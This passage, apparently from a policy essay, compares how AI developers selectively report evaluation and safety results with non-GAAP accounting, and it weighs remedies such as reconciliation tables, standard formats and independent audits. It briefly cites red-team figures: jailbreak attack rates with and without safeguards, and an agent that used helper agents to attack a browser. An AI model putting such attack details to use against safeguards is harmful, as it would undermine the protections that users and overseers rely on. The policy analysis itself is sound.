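A reconciliation has to explain a gap of 69 percentage points, and it can do so in two ways:

| Order of steps | Effect of removing safeguards | Effect of allowing ten attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove safeguards, then add attempts | 19 points | 50 points | 69 points |
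| Add attempts, then remove safeguards | 62 points | 7 points | 69 points |

Accounting adjustments don't have this problem. The invented software company in the earlier example added back $15 million, $10 million and $8 million, for a total of $33 million in any order. Here, removing the safeguards alone adds 19 points and allowing more attempts alone adds 7. The other 43 points appear only when the developer does both, so there is no reason to credit them to one change over the other.

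A developer can therefore report selectively by choosing the order. It can advertise its safeguards by saying they reduce successful attacks by 62 points, and reassure a regulator about stolen weights by saying that losing the safeguards adds only 19 points.

The same thing happens with real results. In OpenAI's test of unintended outcomes in office work, the rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without instructions about permission and 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra with them. Switching models accounts for 15.4 points of the 15.8-point improvement if it is counted before adding the instructions, and 5.0 points if it is counted after. OpenAI published all four rates, so readers can calculate either figure.

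Averaging the two orders would treat them equally, crediting the safeguards with 40.5 points and the attempts with 28.5, but 40.5 does not match any comparison the developer tested. Another option is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the invented example, removing the safeguards multiplies the odds by about 25 with one attempt and 27 with ten, so the order hardly matters. The order may matter more in real results, and few readers are used to odds.

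The full grid is the best solution when only two settings change, because it needs just four numbers. It becomes impractical with more settings, since five settings with two options each produce 32 combinations and can be changed in 120 different orders. A regulator could require the full grid for safeguards and attempts, and a fixed order for everything else. Any reasonable order would work if every developer used it and nobody could choose it after seeing the results.

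### What each remedy would cost and how to game it

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard measure | Readers can compare developers | Somebody must design, run and replace the test | Train for the test or enter a special version |
| Standard format | Readers can see the test setting | Staff time: over 1,000 entries for 50 tests if 23 STREAM criteria apply to each | Give vague answers, such as "standard safeguards" |
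| Reconciliation | Readers can see why two scores differ | Extra test runs | Choose a flattering order or merge several changes into one step |
| Equal prominence | People who read only the headline see both figures | Longer announcements | Announce no figure at all |
| Consistency over time | Readers can see real progress and notice dropped tests | Running old tests alongside new ones | Keep a test's name but change its settings |
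| Confidential full version and public summary | Regulators can see dangerous details | Secure storage and expert staff | Call an embarrassing result dangerous |
| Outside checking | Somebody can catch a false figure | Fees, time and access to the model | Hire a lenient checker or give it a different model |

### Standard measures and formats

A standard measure would easily have dealt with GPT-5's missing tasks, because its rules could count an omitted task as a failure. It would not have helped with Llama 4, because LMArena already rated every model the same way and Meta entered a version that customers could not get. A standard measure therefore also needs a rule about which version to test.

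A standard measure also needs rules about settings. SWE-bench Verified was close to a standard measure of programming ability, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an article by someone who also wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, describes how much developers' test settings varied. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with a planning tool, then ran Claude 4 on all 500 without it. It later turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials, up from 5 for Opus 4.5. OpenAI used its 477-task subset, and Google averaged 10 trials for Gemini 3. Averaging more trials only makes a score steadier, but changing the tools or the reasoning can raise or lower it.

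Companies have a similar problem with EBITDA, a popular profit figure that leaves out interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Staff at the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, found that companies define even the parts of EBITDA differently, according to Deloitte's *A Roadmap to Non-GAAP Financial Measures*. The board has asked for views on whether to standardize such measures.

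*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside organization receive each model at least a week before release and run it with a standard setup. If the developer wished, the organization would also run the model with the developer's own tools. It would publish both scores at launch, much as companies publish GAAP and non-GAAP profit together. This is a good answer to the reasonable objection that no single setup suits every model, since developers train models to work with particular tools. A week is probably enough for ordinary benchmarks but not for difficult safety tests.

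Customers of Pieces and Workado needed to know what counted as an error and which texts the seller had tested, so a standard format would have helped them more than a standard measure. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) found 31 reporting formats in results covering more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It offers a shared format and a public collection for results from test logs, leaderboards and papers, which should reduce the time people spend filling in forms.

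ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation. For instance, a form designed for multiple-choice questions might have nowhere to record the 64 helper agents that Astra used to attack a browser. But nearly every test has a model version, a number of attempts and a set of safeguards, so a short compulsory list of such details, with room for explanation, would avoid most of the problem. The list should include the date of any rival's score, because McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated results.

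### Reconciliation and equal prominence

A reconciliation rule would have required Meta to put the released Maverick's rating beside the 1417 rating. For o3, OpenAI would have had to separate the effects of the new version, the reduced computing effort and the extra problems on the score. Outsiders still cannot separate these effects.

Experience in accounting is a reason to keep expectations low. Calcbench's *2025 Non-GAAP Adjustments Report Is Here* (2025) found that 351 companies in the S&P 500 share index reported adjusted profits for 2024. They made 2,249 adjustments worth $304 billion, and nearly 90% of the companies reported a higher profit than under GAAP. More than 20 years of compulsory reconciliation have not made upward adjustments rare, though these adjustments don't prove bad faith, since most one-time items are losses.

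The usual defense of reconciliation, that readers can reverse any adjustment they reject, is weaker for AI. An investor who thinks share-based pay is a real cost can subtract it in seconds, but a customer who wants the attack rate for ten attempts with safeguards on can get it only if someone has run that test. If the developer published only the reconciliation that goes through 20%, the customer could not calculate the 8%.

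Equal prominence would have been especially useful for o3, because OpenAI's December announcement already included the lower score, which most people forgot. The placement of one-time gains affected even investors' reactions to them, and people reading a launch post are unlikely to be more careful than investors.

AI has no equivalent of a GAAP figure, so a regulator would first have to decide which score must get equal space. A reasonable choice is the result for the product as sold, at its default settings and on one attempt. That result is close to what most customers will get, but it would often understate what the model can do, so it would be a bad basis for judging catastrophic risk. The rule would not bind journalists, who could still put only the more exciting number in a headline.

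### Consistency over time

When a developer replaces a test, it could run the old and new tests together for one release. Suppose last year's model scored 90% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and this year's model scores 92% and 60%. Readers would see that the old test had become too easy to measure most of the improvement. If this year's model had instead scored 80% on the old test, readers would see that the developer was replacing a test on which its model had become worse.

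The SEC already polices some changes in how companies measure their results. Deloitte's *What Is a Potentially Misleading Non-GAAP Measure?* mentions action over a non-GAAP measure that changed between periods. Consistent revenue categories would also have helped Trump Hotels' investors.

A rule could let developers drop an old test after running it alongside its replacement for one release. This would limit the cost for developers, who may object to paying for tests that are no longer useful. Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, updates its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as incomparable. AI developers could at least mark their results the same way when tests change.

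### Confidential reports and outside checks

Regulators need some results that the public should not see, so a confidential report with a public summary is hard to avoid. The summary could state how many tests the developer ran, how many results the summary omits and why. A count of omitted results would give an attacker almost no useful information, and it would make it harder for a developer to run ten tests and report only the best result.

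The public cannot judge whether a missing result is dangerous or merely embarrassing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors read the full version and say whether the omissions are reasonable. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the auditors' full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Reuel and colleagues suggest that evaluators also tell readers where to find the current authoritative version of a report, which would help when the same result appears in several documents.

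An outside check is the most reliable way to detect a false score, because a dishonest developer could put invented numbers into any format or reconciliation. How well it protects against deception depends on the level of assurance it provides. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for developers of advanced models and the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest are not yet feasible. An audit today could therefore find mistakes and some omissions, but a clean result would not prove that the company had been honest.

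Readers also need to know who did the checking. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organizations on how much context they gave. The reports averaged 1.25 out of 2 for explaining what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The paper scored only the reporting, so a low mark is not evidence of a biased evaluation. But without this context, readers can't easily tell a thorough independent test from a brief one that the developer controlled.

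Financial auditors have sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for advising it, so it had good reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor, and answer to a body that inspects their work. US financial auditors already face such inspections, which still find careless and overly mechanical audits. The case for AI audits is that even an imperfect auditor with access is more likely than an outside reader to notice a switched model or a missing result.

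### Where the accounting comparison fails

GAAP gives companies an agreed profit figure from which to start a reconciliation, but AI has no agreed score for capability or safety. O'Reilly (2025) points out in *One Year Later* that accountants standardized practices businesses had developed over centuries, and spent decades refining them before FASB took over in 1973. Evaluators of advanced AI have had a few years, and the products keep changing. The difference between the two fields is a matter of degree, though, because international accounting rules did not define operating profit until IFRS 18.

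Unlike a dollar of revenue, which means nearly the same thing from one year to the next, a benchmark can also become useless once models have trained on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark the models had seen in training. ISED recommends keeping a large proportion of test questions secret, preferably held by an impartial organization. This keeps the test useful for longer but makes it harder for everyone else to inspect.

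Accounting details are rarely dangerous, but some details of an AI reconciliation, such as the effect of each classifier, could help an attacker. The public version would therefore sometimes have to combine several safeguards into one step. An accountant would normally distrust a combined step, so an independent auditor should see the separate figures.

AI has no equivalent of audited accounts. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with records held by banks, customers and suppliers. The developer may hold the only complete record of an internal AI test, and no general rule requires an auditor to sign a system card. AI results are easier to check than accounts in one respect, because an outsider with the same model, questions and settings can rerun a test. This is no longer possible if the developer withdraws the model or changes it without keeping the old version.

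Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US policy research group, goes further. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, he told the US government in 2023 that auditing an algorithm is "nothing like auditing an accounting ledger", where the numbers either add up or don't. He argued that people disagree about the values an AI system should serve and often can't measure them. This is a strong objection to auditing whether a model is "fair" or "beneficial", but a much weaker one to auditing whether a developer ran 477 tasks or 500. Thierer also makes accounting sound simpler than it is, since the SEC objected to DXC's numbers even though they added up.

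Thierer also objects to the cost. He cites a European Commission estimate that the AI Act would cost a business $193,000 to $330,000 up front and about $71,400 a year in maintenance. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $330,000 is less than 0.07% of one year's revenue. The estimate did not cover deep audits of the most advanced models, which could cost far more, but developers of that size could probably afford those too. The objection is stronger for small companies, which is a good reason to exempt them.

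### Proposals to borrow from accounting

O'Reilly, a director of the AI Disclosures Project, proposed "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" modeled on GAAP. He wanted companies to share the measures they already use to run their AI systems, so that standards could be based on practice. A year later, the project acknowledged that it had made little progress at first because it was hard to devise a standard language for such a new technology. It has since become more interested in the logs and monitoring data that companies already keep. These could help an auditor check how a developer ran a test, even if the industry never agrees on a standard score.

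*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) comes closer to a reconciliation. It would require developers to produce an itemized report on the cost and computing effort of building a model, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. Computing effort is easier to itemize than capability because a developer can add up the operations in separate training runs. The report would help regulators apply laws that define advanced models by computing effort, but it would not explain why two attack rates differ.

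Other proposals borrow from auditing. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, collected several in *Financial Assurance* (2024), including a board to oversee AI auditors and a yearly review of companies' internal controls that an auditor would have to confirm. One supporter, the accounting firm PwC, called financial reporting "the gold standard" for reliable information about companies. PwC has an interest in the idea because it sells audits. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues that the government should require audits by professional auditors.

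Some doubt that the AI auditing profession is ready. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which takes financial auditing as a model, warns that AI auditing lacks widely adopted criteria and strong safeguards for quality, and that companies could capture standard-setting. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* reports that commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before such criteria existed. Some feared "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to look responsible. *Outsider Oversight* surveyed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms.

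Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, which would require model cards, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records matter for selective reporting because an auditor who arrives after a launch cannot count the tests a developer ran unless someone recorded each one.

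Two of the bill's backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had earlier released a draft called the Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compares the draft's audits to those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because a developer would write its own safety plan and an auditor would judge whether the plan was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The article supports this approach but warns that auditors could come to treat the work as a formality unless the law sets a minimum standard. It also found that nothing in the draft tied the model a developer tested to the one it released, so a company could assess one version and release another without the change appearing in any record the law required.

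Under the article's proposal, the developer would register a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, and an auditor would compare it with the released version. This would be cheap, and it would have exposed the Llama 4 substitution on launch day. A matching fingerprint would not be enough for GPT-6 Astra, because the same weights could be behind both its 2.4% and 92% figures. The developer would also have to register the safeguards, tools and effort setting.
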